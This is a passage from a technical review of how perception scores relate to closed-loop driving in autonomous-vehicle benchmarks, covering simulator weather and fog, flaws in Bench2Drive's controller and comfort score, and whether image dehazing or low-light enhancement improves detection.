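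Li and Yang also tracked one lidar detector through 15 rounds of training. NDS tended to rise until the end, while PKL and TIP hardly improved after the seventh round. They suggest that stopping training early might have been better for driving. They may be right, but their evidence comes from recorded scenes, so the claim needs a closed-loop test.

### Sixteen detectors in front of one planner

Schreier and colleagues tested this with 16 lidar detectors, which they made by training eight designs and saving each one after 36 and 72 hours. Each detector fed the same tracker and planner, a neural network called PlanT, on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. The car got its lane and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator, so only the detection of road users varied.

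They then correlated each detector's average scores with its average driving score and its number of collisions. Besides the detection scores they tested a planner-centred measure. It was the distance between the path that PlanT planned with the true objects and the one it planned with the detected objects, either averaged over the path or taken at its end. The table gives the size of each correlation, ignoring its sign:

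| Score | With driving score | With collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| mAP | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average path displacement | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| mAP weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Final path displacement | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Schreier and colleagues provide the best evidence for the standard scores, and their results go against the expectation that a planner-centred measure must predict driving performance better. Weighting mAP towards nearby objects raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with driving score. They suggest that the weighting favours detectors that lead to defensive driving, so the car completes less of its route.

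The ranking of the scores is less certain than the general finding. With 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.47 to 0.92 for the 0.784 result and about 0.62 to 0.95 for the 0.852 result. Two snapshots of the same design also aren't independent. The study did not test PKL, so the weak result for path displacement is only indirect evidence against it.

Schreier and colleagues acknowledge that another planner might rely on different properties of the objects, and that the driving score is a crude summary of driving. A further limit is that they computed the detection scores on logs from the same drives that produced the driving scores, so each detector was scored on the situations that driving with it had led to. Scores from a detection benchmark, which uses one fixed set of recordings, might predict driving less well.

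A second closed-loop study, *USC* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), connected detectors to an automatic emergency braking function in simulation. The same team's *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) lists the correlations with collision rate as 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS and 0.925 for a modified NDS. The modified score gives credit to predicted boxes that fully cover the object as seen from the car and are no farther away than the object. That makes sense for emergency braking, where overestimating the distance delays the response.

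In the 2026 work, the team also retrained SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, with extra weight on the side of each object that faces the car. Averaged over ten training runs, the standard score, NDS, worsened from 52.4 to 51.5, while the share of planned paths that would have hit something fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. The paths were planned on recorded data, so this improvement in planning may or may not carry over to driving.

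### Scores for complete driving models

The usual open-loop score for a complete driving model is the distance between its planned path and the path the human driver took in the recording. This score has been a poor predictor of closed-loop driving. Schreier and colleagues cite two simulator studies, by Codevilla and colleagues in CARLA and by Dauner and colleagues in nuPlan, that found little or no correlation between open-loop accuracy and closed-loop driving. Haq and colleagues concluded that open-loop results could not be used to test the safety of a lane-keeping network, although a later replication with better methods found a closer relationship. On the nuScenes dataset, a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best models' open-loop score.

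*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* pairs published open-loop and closed-loop results for seven models. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.43) between displacement from the human path and the Bench2Drive driving score. However, the seven pairs listed in the paper give about −0.14, and without the worst model the correlation turns positive, meaning that models with larger errors tend to drive better. None of these figures differs reliably from zero, since with seven models a correlation would need a magnitude of nearly 0.8 to do so.

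The paper then turns to NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that rates a planned four-second path by its consequences instead of its distance from a human's. Other vehicles follow their recorded paths, and the score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12.

The score measures whether a path avoids collisions that would be the car's fault (NC) and stays on the drivable surface (DAC). A path that fails on either loses most or all of its score. The score also rewards keeping a time margin to other vehicles (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). Across eight models, the rank correlation between this score and the Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90 (p = 0.002).

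Only three models, UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt, are in both comparisons. Their displacement errors are 0.73, 0.82 and 0.92 metres, but their driving improves in the same order, so the model closest to the human path drives worst. Their NAVSIM scores, 83.4, 86.5 and 88.6, rise as their driving improves.

NAVSIM's score still misranks some models. SafeDrive had the best marks of the eight for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a margin, and ranked third overall, but it came fifth in closed-loop driving. The paper attributes this to Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with driving score, while collision avoidance had only 0.45, partly because the eight models' collision scores varied so little, from 97.8 to 99.5. The models also differ in sensors, network size and training data, and a repeat run of the same model can change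 its driving score by about five points.

*DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares open-loop and closed-loop scores on its own benchmark, which recreates recorded traffic at 15 intersections in CARLA. A network that knew only the car's past motion did badly on both, with an average open-loop displacement error of 8.36 metres and a closed-loop driving score of 29. Open-loop scores can therefore identify a very weak model if the scenes are hard enough. Among the good models, however, the open-loop and closed-loop rankings differed. VAD had a smaller displacement error than UniAD (0.89 metres against 1.08) but completed fewer of its routes without a collision or violation (35% against 47%).

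They also compared snapshots of UniAD from a single training run, which removes most of the differences between models. Displacement error barely changed during training, and its trend did not match the driving score's. The rate of collisions along the planned paths followed the driving score but fluctuated far more. A developer using either measure to choose between two snapshots could easily pick the worse one.

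### Why these results do not contradict one another

"Displacement error" means different things in these studies. Schreier and colleagues compared two plans from the same planner, so any difference came from perception. The Bench2Drive comparison measured distance from a human's path, and Guan and colleagues note that this often penalises valid alternatives, such as waiting behind a cyclist where the human overtook. A correlation of 0.78 between displacement error and driving performance in one study is therefore consistent with no correlation in the other.

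How well a score predicts driving also depends on how much the models differ in quality. Ranking the five main models in *DriveE2E* by displacement error gives a rank correlation of 0.7 with their ranking by driving score, but for the best three alone the correlation is −0.5. Five models are too few to prove anything, but it is common for a rough score to separate good models from bad ones and still fail to separate good models from slightly better ones, and most improvements in perception are that small.

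The studies also differ in what they held constant. Schreier and colleagues kept the planner fixed and changed the detector, while the Bench2Drive comparison changed everything at once. That paper also summarises work by Waymo researchers, who found that within one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fall together in a regular way as data and computing power grow. They found that this relationship does not hold across families.

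### One model in changing weather

These results do not show what happens when the same model drives in different weather. No published study appears to test whether perception scores correlate with closed-loop driving specifically in fog or at night. Schreier and colleagues do not break down their results by weather, and their detectors used lidar, which darkness hardly affects. The Bench2Drive comparison does not separate conditions either. *DriveE2E* includes fog and night scenes but compares open-loop and closed-loop scores only for all conditions together.

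The closest evidence comes from an open-loop study, *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), which compared mAP with PKL on nuScenes. The two metrics ranked three detectors in the same order but responded differently to rain, darkness and the car's speed. For one detector, mAP was 0.49 when the car was stationary and 0.51 when it was moving slowly, while PKL, for which higher is worse, rose from 0.13 to 1.35. A missed object has little effect on the plan of a stationary car. Two metrics can therefore rank detectors identically but give different results for the conditions in which a given detector performs poorly.

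Fog could similarly weaken the link between perception scores and driving, because it changes which objects the detector misses. In a hypothetical set of 100 objects, 80 are within 40 metres and 20 are farther away. A mediocre detector in clear air finds 64 of the near objects and 16 of the far ones. A much better detector in fog finds 79 near objects and 1 far one. Both have a recall of 80%. The car in the earlier fog example needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road, so at that speed the better detector in fog is the safer of the two. At 72 km/h the car needs 43 metres, and that detector almost never detects an object early enough for the car to stop.

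A correlation from clear-weather tests would predict the same driving score for both detectors. It would also predict the same improvement from ten extra detections at 15 metres as from ten at 45 metres, although at 72 km/h only those at 45 metres could let the car stop in time. The prediction is even less accurate if the planner slows down in fog, because slower driving can lower the score by itself.

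Image-quality scores also don't reliably predict performance at later stages. Panwar and colleagues ranked three fog-removal methods by image quality and by detection score, and the two rankings differed. Either could also differ from a ranking by how well a car drives with each method.

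## Which benchmarks test driving in poor visibility?

The common driving benchmarks don't treat visibility as a variable, which is one reason nobody has tied perception scores to closed-loop driving in fog. Measuring how perception gains carry over to control in fog would require a closed-loop test that repeats the same route in clear air and at several measured fog densities. The test would have to change the lidar data and road grip along with the image, and its scoring would have to distinguish a sensible stop from a car that is stuck. Existing benchmarks have some of these features, but none of the widely used ones has them all.

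### Weather in CARLA

Weather in the CARLA simulator is a set of numbers for cloud, rain, road wetness, fog density, the sun's height and a few other things. Most run from 0 to 100, but the sun's height is an angle, which is negative at night. The light-rain setting in *LANTERN* (2026), a closed-loop test of cars that receive warnings, has rain at 25, wetness at 80, fog at 4 and the sun 40 degrees above the horizon. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), which generates bad-weather images for training, sets fog density between 20 and 40 for its foggy scenes.

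A fog density of 30 is a simulator setting, not a visibility in metres. To relate it to the attenuation coefficient b, an experimenter has to place objects at known distances in the simulated fog and measure how much contrast they lose. The distance at which the fog begins matters just as much. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* starts its fog 7 to 20 metres from the camera, whereas real fog starts at the lens. If b is 0.03 per metre, a car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast when the fog starts at the lens and 41% when it starts at 20 metres. Two teams that use the same density but different starting distances could therefore test very different conditions.

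According to CARLA's documentation, the weather settings affect only ordinary camera images, not the other sensors or the car's physics. Unless the experimenter alters the lidar separately, a car in simulated fog gets a murky image but a clear-weather lidar scan. Comparing a camera-only model with a camera-and-lidar model in that fog would therefore overstate the benefit of lidar, because real fog weakens lidar echoes considerably.

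A benchmark also needs to change the road's grip to match the weather. CARLA has no built-in snow surface, so *VLM-CASE* (2026), which tests a method for adjusting a car's safety margins to conditions, lays a snow texture over the road and lowers the tyre friction. Its friction coefficients are 0.8 for dry road, 0.4 for wet and 0.2 for snow, which give braking distances of about 18, 35 and 71 metres at 60 km/h. A benchmark that changes only the image lets the car brake in heavy rain as if the road were dry, and so understates how early the car has to detect an obstacle.

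### The early weather tests

The first CARLA benchmark, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with the simulator in 2017, included a weather test. They trained models in four weathers and tested them in those and two others, in both a familiar town and an unfamiliar one. Performance fell far more in the unfamiliar town than in the unfamiliar weather. NoCrash, which Codevilla and colleagues introduced in 2019, also tested models in weather they hadn't been trained in, but added denser traffic and counted a run as a failure if the car hit something.

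Both tests measured whether a model could handle weather missing from its training data, rather than poor visibility specifically. A wet road at sunset may be new to a network and still be easy to see. Neither test included fog, which is also absent from some later CARLA work. *AppleVLM* (2026) lists its weather conditions as clear, cloudy, wet-cloudy, and three strengths of rain, each at noon, sunset or night.

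Longest6, a set of 36 longer CARLA routes in dense traffic, covers more conditions by pairing six weathers with six times of day, but each combination occurs on only one route. If a car does badly on the route with hard rain at night, the cause could be the rain, the darkness or an awkward junction.

### Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive, the source of many of the driving scores quoted so far, has the same problem on a larger scale. It has 220 test routes, five for each of 44 types of dangerous situation, such as a vehicle cutting in or a construction site blocking the lane. Each route is about 150 metres long and contains one such situation. The training data cover 23 weathers, including fog and rain, and each test route has its own weather. The five routes for one type of situation differ in both place and weather, and no route is repeated in clear air for comparison.

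Results are not usually broken down by weather. The public leaderboard of *Bench2Drive* gives one driving score per model. The scripts in Thinklab-SJTU's *Bench2Drive* code repository also compute a success rate, efficiency, smoothness and a score for each driving ability, such as merging or overtaking. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) gives separate results for each of the 44 types of situation, but not for different weather conditions.

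A breakdown by weather would be easy to compute from the logs but not very informative. If the 220 routes were spread evenly over 23 weathers, each weather would have fewer than ten. Even with ten foggy routes, a model that succeeded on eight would have a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97% for its success rate, and those routes might happen to contain easy situations.

Overall scores have risen close to the maximum. The highest entry on the leaderboard in June 2026 was AlignDrive, at 89.07. In November, *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 97.71 for a system that combines a trained driving model called AutoMoT with hand-built driving skills, perception tools and a safety filter. The system succeeded on 204 of the 220 routes (92.73%). It scored 97.66 on version 0.0.4 of the benchmark, which has a new set of routes. PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that receives the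 true state of the scene from the simulator and so has perfect perception, scored 97.02 on the older routes.

A system that relies on sensors has therefore matched PDM-Lite, which has perfect information. That would be hard if fog and darkness on these routes caused many perception errors that affected driving, so Bench2Drive's weather probably seldom decides the outcome. A better planner with the same perfect information might outscore PDM-Lite, but even a perfect run would add only 2.3 points to the best result, so a better fog detector could raise the score very little.

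The high score also doesn't mean the driving problem is solved. Huang and colleagues used coding agents to revise their system based on records of its Bench2Drive runs, and held out Longest6 as a test. The system scored 52 on Longest6, up from 25 for AutoMoT alone. Longest6 has longer routes, which give a car more chances to collect penalties, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Bench2Drive's, but 52 is far from saturation. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) had already described Bench2Drive as a kind of "training" benchmark, because the models have seen the test towns in training.

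*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports that parked vehicles in the training data are labelled in only two towns, and that the boxes for many pedestrians and traffic signs are in the wrong place. A detector that correctly finds an unlabelled parked car would lose mAP for it. Comparing perception scores on these labels with driving scores would therefore rely on a faulty measure of perception.

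### When the test harness does the driving

The other side of the comparison has faults too. *Comfortably Stuck*, published in October 2026, found that Bench2Drive's own software sometimes steers in place of the model. Many models output a path, which a default controller turns into steering. The controller computes one steering angle towards a point on the model's path about 4 metres ahead and another towards a point on the route that the benchmark supplies. It uses the second angle if that angle is smaller or the tracking error is large. This rule was meant to reduce jitter on straight roads, but in some scenarios the controller overrode the model in more than half of all frames.

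When the experimenters switched this off on Dev10, a ten-route subset for quick tests, the driving score of the model UniAD fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD, a model of similar design, went from 52.37 to 52.49. A dummy driver that ignored sensor data, held a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the route point scored 48.57, within five points of both models under the default settings.

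This complicates any test of visibility. If fog pushes a model's steering to one side, the controller may replace the bad angle with a good one, and the fog will seem harmless. The controller could also hide a real improvement, because swerving around a newly detected obstacle takes a sharp angle and the controller tends to choose the smaller one. If a car with no perception can score 48.57, a car that loses its perception in fog may not score much lower.

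A second fault is the position of the route point, which was typically 5 metres ahead of the car in UniAD's training data but typically 65 metres ahead, and sometimes behind the car, in the test. Correcting this after removing the steering override raised UniAD's score from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32. The mismatch is unrelated to weather, but a model that is already outside its training conditions in clear air is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of fog.

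### A comfort score for standing still

Bench2Drive also measures comfort. It cuts each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and turning motion all stay within limits. *Comfortably Stuck* found several errors in the code. The limits came from nuPlan, a benchmark for planners that records motion ten times a second, but CARLA records it twenty times a second, so the calculated jerk was twice its true value. The code also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates about 57 times too large. As a result, almost every segment with a moving car failed, while a stationary car always passed.

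Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time spent standing still. VAD and UniAD had the two highest comfort scores and the two lowest driving scores, and spent nearly half their time stationary. Fixing the code reduced the correlation only to 0.66, because each second a car stood still was still counted as a comfortable segment. The proposed remedy divides the route into 100 equal stretches and scores each one the car drives, so standing still adds nothing to the score. This change reduced the correlation to 0.06.

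Poor visibility makes this fault worse. Suppose that a car takes 40 seconds to finish a route in clear air and stays within the comfort limits for 4 of them, which gives a score of 10%. In fog, it covers half the route in 20 seconds, stays within the limits for 2 of them, and then stands still for a minute. Its score is now 78%, because it was within the limits for 62 of 80 seconds. A reader might conclude that the car drives more smoothly in fog, when the score rose only because the car stopped.

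The loss of a working comfort measure matters because earlier detection often makes braking gentler without changing whether the car crashes. At 60 km/h with half a second of delay, a car that detects an obstacle at 40 metres has to brake at 4.4 m/s² to stop in time. If it detects the obstacle at 50 metres, it needs only 3.3 m/s². The collision count is the same in both cases, but a sound comfort score could measure the difference. Even the corrected score can't determine whether a stop was justified, which requires comparing the car's speed with the distance over which it could detect obstacles.

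### Closed-loop tests with faulty inputs

Bench2Drive-Robust, published in May 2026, adds dropped frames, partial views, errors in the car's estimated position and speed, and computing delay to Bench2Drive while the car drives. It doesn't test weather, but several of these faults resemble effects that bad weather has later in the driving cycle. A partial view is like the image from a lens with mud on one side. Dropped frames interrupt detection much as flickering does at the edge of the detection range, though they remove every object at once instead of just the faint ones.

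Its delay test is relevant to removing fog from images, because that processing takes time and the *SWIFT* experiments showed that delay alone can ruin a good model's performance. None of these faults reproduces the main effect of fog, which is that contrast falls with distance. A model could cope well with dropped frames and still fail to detect a stopped lorry 50 metres away in fog, so results under these faults don't show how well a model would drive in fog.

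Image noise comes somewhat closer to a visibility test, since darkness makes images noisy. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) ran five models on Dev10 with strong random noise in the images, and compared each with its own runs on clean images over the same routes. Matching the routes is a strength that most weather tests lack, but the test covered only ten routes and one strength of noise. Random noise also averages out over neighbouring pixels and successive frames, whereas the low contrast of a dark coat against a dark hedge does not.

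### Fail2Drive and the value of matched routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is the best template for a visibility benchmark, although it doesn't test the effects of fog, rain or darkness. It has 100 pairs of routes in CARLA and covers 17 kinds of change. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one adds a single change, such as an animal crossing the road where the models have only encountered pedestrians. Any difference in score therefore comes from that change or from random variation, which the benchmark reduces by averaging three runs.

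Across seven trained models, the changes lowered the success rate by an average of 22.8%. The loss depended heavily on what the car had to do. For the four strongest models, the combined score (the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate) fell by 7.2% when the car only had to slow down for an unfamiliar object, such as an animal. It fell by 53.6% when the car had to do something that was rare in its training, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road.

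These failures often occurred despite correct perception. On one blocked road, TransFuser++, a model with a camera and lidar, correctly detected the vehicle in its way but still planned to continue at full speed. PlanT 2.0 gets the true positions of all objects from the simulator, so its perception cannot fail, yet its combined score fell by 25%. In one construction scene, it scored 100 with the usual traffic cones and 0 after the experimenters removed them. It still received the position of the large warning sign that blocked the lane. Conversely, TransFuser++ misjudged which way a badly parked car was facing but sometimes still drove around it safely.

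PlanT lacked a general rule that a blocked lane is a reason to stop, so a better fog detector would not have helped it. Driving in fog requires the same kind of rule for when a car can't tell what lies ahead. Fail2Drive gives good evidence that many current models lack this kind of rule.

In the scenario closest to bad weather, stop signs are partly covered, in one version by snow. Three of the four strongest models coped. SimLingo, which uses one front camera and a language model, committed a stop-sign offence in 33% of runs, up from 6%. It usually still recognised the sign but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as an offence. From the scores alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that the model had missed the sign.

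### Is there a graded-weather benchmark?

No closed-loop benchmark with graded fog, rain or darkness appears to have become standard. LANTERN has 24 pairs of routes in each of five fixed weather conditions, but the conditions are mild, with fog settings from 2 to 5 out of 100 and nothing darker than dusk. Both routes in a pair have the same weather, so comparing them is fair but doesn't measure the effect of the weather.

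VLM-CASE comes closer. Its car follows another vehicle in clear daylight, in fog, and at night with strong, partial or no lighting, at several speeds. A separate group of runs changes only the road surface, and a third combines hazards, such as heavy rain on a wet road at night, while the vehicle ahead brakes hard to a stop. Varying visibility and friction separately helps show whether a car crashed because it detected the other vehicle late or because it took longer to brake. But the tests include only one level of fog and two stretches of road, and they were built to evaluate one method.

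Two collections could also grow into such a benchmark. DriveE2E, from Yu and colleagues, has 800 traffic scenes, including some in fog and at night. But its other road users replay their recorded movements and don't react to the car being tested, so if that car slows down in fog, the vehicle behind may drive into it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose Safety2Drive, a library of closed-loop scenarios that follow regulatory test requirements.

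The gap exists partly because the tests take so long to run. Bench2Drive's routes total about 33 kilometres. Driving them three times each in clear air and in three densities of fog would cover about 400 kilometres. At the pace of the detector tests by Schreier and colleagues, that would take roughly 22 days on one graphics card. A large laboratory could manage this, but it is far too slow for checking every change to a detector.

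### Recorded drives with added fog

Open-loop tests need far fewer resources, and most studies of corrupted sensor data use them. These studies usually build on NAVSIM, which scores a planned four-second path. Its second version, NAVSIMv2, also starts the car from slightly altered positions to test whether the model would recover. In both versions the model plans only once, so neither can test whether a car drifts further off course with each new foggy frame.

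*GWMDriveVLA* (2026) scores driving models in this way on clean inputs and on nine kinds of corruption. Its baseline model lost an average of only 1.28 points out of 100 under corruption. The overall score is the average over all ten conditions, so perfect robustness could raise it by at most 0.9 × 1.28, or 1.15 points. Either the model is already very robust, or its path depends so little on the images that the test misses most of the harm from corruption.

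*Lost in Fog* (2026) perturbed the images given to a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a path. Heavy noise increased the average path error by 0.30 metres, from about 2.0 metres, and changed the written reasoning in 52.7% of cases. The model could not have driven in real time, because it needed 8 to 15 seconds for each plan, and a car at 50 km/h covers more than 100 metres in that time. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests six kinds of sensor corruption, with 250 scenes for each, and also scores only the predicted path.

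nuPlan takes a different approach. It runs in a closed loop but gives the planner a list of objects instead of sensor data, so experimenters can add perception errors directly. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) put random errors into the objects' sizes, positions and headings, with magnitudes taken from a real perception system. The score of one planner fell from 0.67 to 0.64. That fits the earlier evidence that random position errors do little damage. It isn't evidence about fog, because the perturbation never made an object disappear.

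### Simulators rebuilt from recordings

CARLA's images look like a video game, and a network trained on real images may fail on them for that reason alone. Newer simulators such as HUGSIM start from real recordings. HUGSIM represents a recorded street as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs in three dimensions, a method called Gaussian splatting. A computer adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded images, and can then draw the street from positions where the real car never was. This closes the loop, because the driving model can leave the recorded path and still get a realistic view. However, *Comfortably Stuck* points out that HUGSIM scores the path the model planned at each step, not the path the car drove. Delay or poor control could therefore spoil the drive without affecting the score.

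NeuroNCAP, from 2024, uses similar rendering to put vehicles on a collision course with the car. Its score suits the study of visibility because it gives partial credit for hitting something more slowly. Avoiding the crash earns 5 points, and a crash earns 4 × (1 − impact speed / impact speed without any reaction). In the earlier example of a car at 90 km/h in fog, the old detector's impact at 62 km/h would score 1.2 and the improved detector's impact at 48 km/h would score 1.9. A simple collision count would rate them equally. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of testing to 300 interactive scenarios of eight types, and *AutoAgent0* (2026) uses another photorealistic benchmark, NavSafe-∞. All of these focus on dangerous traffic rather than weather.

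A street rebuilt from recordings would be well suited to simulating fog. The simulator has the distance to every surface, so it could apply Koschmieder's law to each pixel and weaken each lidar echo using the same value of b, which would keep the camera and lidar consistent. Night is harder to simulate because the recorded colours already include daylight and shadows, and the simulator would have to work out how the same street looks under headlamps. Views far from the recorded path also tend to be blurred, so if a detector misses a pedestrian there, the blur may be the cause rather than the fog.

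A generative world model is a network trained on large amounts of driving data to produce the next moment's sensor data from earlier sensor data and the car's actions. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, announced one in February 2026 that generates both camera and lidar data and can change the weather or time of day on request. It could put a car into conditions that rarely occur in recordings. But a request for "dense fog" doesn't specify b, so someone would have to measure the visibility in the generated scene. The network also learned what fog looks like from examples, so its lidar echoes may not fade at the rate its images imply. And if a pedestrian disappears behind generated fog, it may be unclear whether the pedestrian is still in the scene and could be hit.

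Image quality is a poor check on simulated weather, because a scene can look convincing to people and still be much easier or harder for a detector than the real thing. A better check would be to measure a detector's range in real fog of known visibility, reproduce the same scene in the simulator, and compare the detector's range there. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their conclusions to simulation, and argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. "Necessary" seems too strong for weather, since a model could fail in CARLA's fog because the simulated fog looks odd, yet cope well with real fog.

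| Benchmark | Loop | Conditions | Input | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoCrash | Closed | Familiar and new weather, no fog | Camera | Routes without a crash |
| Longest6 | Closed | 36 pairings of weather and time of day, one route each | Camera, lidar | Driving score |
| Bench2Drive | Closed | Varied weather, not matched or reported separately | Camera, lidar | Driving score, success rate |
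| Bench2Drive-Robust | Closed | Dropped frames, partial views, position and speed errors, delay | As Bench2Drive | Driving score |
| Fail2Drive | Closed | 17 changes to objects and layout, no weather | Camera, lidar | Loss between matched routes |
| *VLM-CASE* | Closed | Fog, rain, three levels of night lighting, three road surfaces | Camera | Safety in following and braking |
| nuPlan | Closed | Random errors in detected objects | Object list | Planner score |
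| NAVSIM | Open | Recorded conditions; others add corruptions | Camera, lidar | Rating of a four-second path |
| HUGSIM | Closed | Rebuilt recordings | Camera | Rating of each planned path |
| NeuroNCAP | Closed | Rebuilt recordings with vehicles on a collision course | Camera | Crash avoidance and impact speed |

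## Does restoring the image help the car drive?

Image restoration removes haze, rain, noise or darkness from an image before other software uses it. It is convenient because engineers can add it in front of an existing detector or driving model without changing the rest of the system. Restoration helps the car drive only if the better image leads to better detections, those detections lead to a better plan, and that plan leads to better driving, but most studies test only the first one or two of these steps.

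### What restoration can and cannot recover

Dehazing runs Koschmieder's law backwards. If the software knows the atmospheric light A and the transmission t at a pixel, it can calculate the clear-air brightness:

J = A + (I − A)/t.

The foggiest part of the image gives a fair estimate of A. The transmission t is harder to estimate because it depends on distance, which a single image doesn't record. The dark channel prior, a well-known method from 2009, relies on the fact that in outdoor photographs taken in clear air, almost every small patch contains a pixel that is nearly black in at least one of the three colours. Fog brightens that pixel, so the darkest value in a patch indicates how much fog is in front of it. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues, 2026) describes how trained networks replaced such rules, at first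 estimating t and later predicting the clear image directly.

Dividing by t restores contrast but multiplies the noise by the same factor. Suppose an object differs from its background by 40 brightness levels out of 255 in clear air, and the camera's noise is about 2 levels. In moderate fog, with b at 0.03 per metre, the difference shrinks to 9 levels at 50 metres and 2 at 100 metres. Perfect dehazing restores the difference to 40 levels at both distances, but it also raises the noise to 9 levels at 50 metres and 40 at 100 metres, so the distant object is as hard to distinguish as before.

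Low-light enhancement has the same limit. A network trains on pairs of dark and well-lit images of the same scene and learns to brighten dark regions while smoothing out noise. It cannot recover an outline that the noise has completely obscured. Where glare has saturated a pixel or mud covers it, no signal remains to amplify.

Software computes the restored image from the degraded one, so a detector could in principle learn to do the same processing itself. Restoration can still help by turning an unfamiliar image into the kind that an existing detector was built for. It can also add information from outside the image, such as an earlier frame or general knowledge of what roads look like. Relying on general knowledge is risky because a network that replaces a smear with plausible road surface may erase the pedestrian behind it.

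Real images often combine rain, darkness and blur, and the order in which software removes them affects the result. *JarvisIR* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, to choose restoration tools and their order. Real bad-weather images have no clear version to compare with, so networks that rate image quality supplied the training signal. The reported 50% improvement over existing methods was also measured with image-quality ratings. It is therefore evidence only that restoration improves the image, and even that evidence is weaker because training and evaluation relied on the same kind of score.

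### Image quality and detection in fog

Panwar and colleagues used FogDrive to test whether better images lead to better detection. FogDrive has 666 simulated scenes, half by day and half by night, each in clear air and at three fog densities. They trained a vehicle detector on clear images and tested it on foggy ones, either unprocessed or processed by one of three dehazers. The dehazers were the dark channel prior, the small network DehazeFormer as its developers released it, and the same network after further training on FogDrive's pairs of clear and foggy images.

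They measured image quality mainly by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the result with the true clear image:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared pixel error).

The table gives PSNR, in decibels, followed by mAP. A 10-decibel gain in PSNR means the squared error is one-tenth as large. On clear images, the detector's mAP was 0.692.

| Image given to the detector | Light fog | Moderate fog | Dense fog |
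|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy, untouched | 14.00 / 0.561 | 12.92 / 0.459 | 11.58 / 0.272 |
| Dark channel prior | 12.95 / 0.627 | 12.87 / 0.557 | 12.56 / 0.438 |
| DehazeFormer, as released | 14.84 / 0.585 | 14.25 / 0.501 | 13.15 / 0.327 |
| DehazeFormer, trained on FogDrive | 26.43 / 0.609 | 25.46 / 0.559 | 22.78 / 0.415 |

Every dehazer improved detection, but their ranking by PSNR differs from their ranking by mAP. The further-trained DehazeFormer had by far the highest PSNR and the dark channel prior had the lowest. Yet the dark channel prior had the highest mAP in light and dense fog and was practically level with the best in moderate fog. In light fog, its squared pixel error was 22 times that of the further-trained network, and its image was further from the clear original than the untreated foggy image was. Panwar and colleagues argue that the rankings differ because PSNR depends on faithful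 colour and texture, whereas a detector relies more on outlines and contrast, which the dark channel prior exaggerates.

The test frames come from only about 20 scenes, so a 0.02 gap in mAP between two dehazers could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that a very large gain in image quality brought no clear advantage in detection.

The best dehazer recovered about half of the lost mAP in light fog and 40% in dense fog. Panwar and colleagues attribute this limit to information that the fog destroyed, but that can explain only a small part of it, because a detector trained directly on dense fog scored 0.647 on the same images. Most of the information was still there, but dehazing didn't put it in a form that the clear-weather detector could use. Panwar and colleagues did not try training the detector on dehazed images, which might have closed some of the gap.

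Pouladi and colleagues found something similar when detecting small drones against the sky. Restoration helped most when the detector had trained only on clear images. They chose DehazeFormer for its image-quality scores, and FogDrive's results suggest another dehazer might have helped their detectors more.

Neither result can be converted into metres of detection range. FogDrive's detection scores aren't split by distance, so the recovered vehicles may be ones the car could already have stopped for. The dataset also has no pedestrian labels.

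### Day and night images of the same road

A night-time version of this experiment needs pairs of real images, because darkening a daytime photograph doesn't reproduce headlamps and street lights. Ordinary driving can't supply such pairs, since no driver repeats a route exactly and traffic moves between trips. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected them for *DarkDriving* on a closed 69-acre test field at Chang'an University. A person first drove each route at about 14 km/h. An automated car then followed the recorded path once by day and once by night, using lidar and a detailed map to find its position, while the other vehicles stayed parked in the same places. For each daytime image, software looked for a night image taken within 5 centimetres of the same position. It found 13,811 pairs, and 9,538 remained after four people removed bad matches.

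The next table compares some of the enhancers on PSNR and on average precision for cars, the only class the dataset labels. It gives average precision for two detectors, one with general training and one trained further on DarkDriving's daytime images.

| Image given to the detector | PSNR | General detector | Detector tuned on daytime images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night image, untouched | 6.58 | 0.316 | 0.166 |
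| LLFormer | 22.95 | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| Retinexformer | 23.66 | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| SNR-Aware | 28.55 | 0.363 | 0.550 |

Retinexformer brought the image much closer to daylight but nearly halved the general detector's score. Of the six enhancers that Wang and colleagues tried with that detector, only SNR-Aware gave a better score than the untouched night image. SNR-Aware's gain was much larger with the other detector, which fits the idea that restoration mainly helps detectors specialised for clear daylight images.

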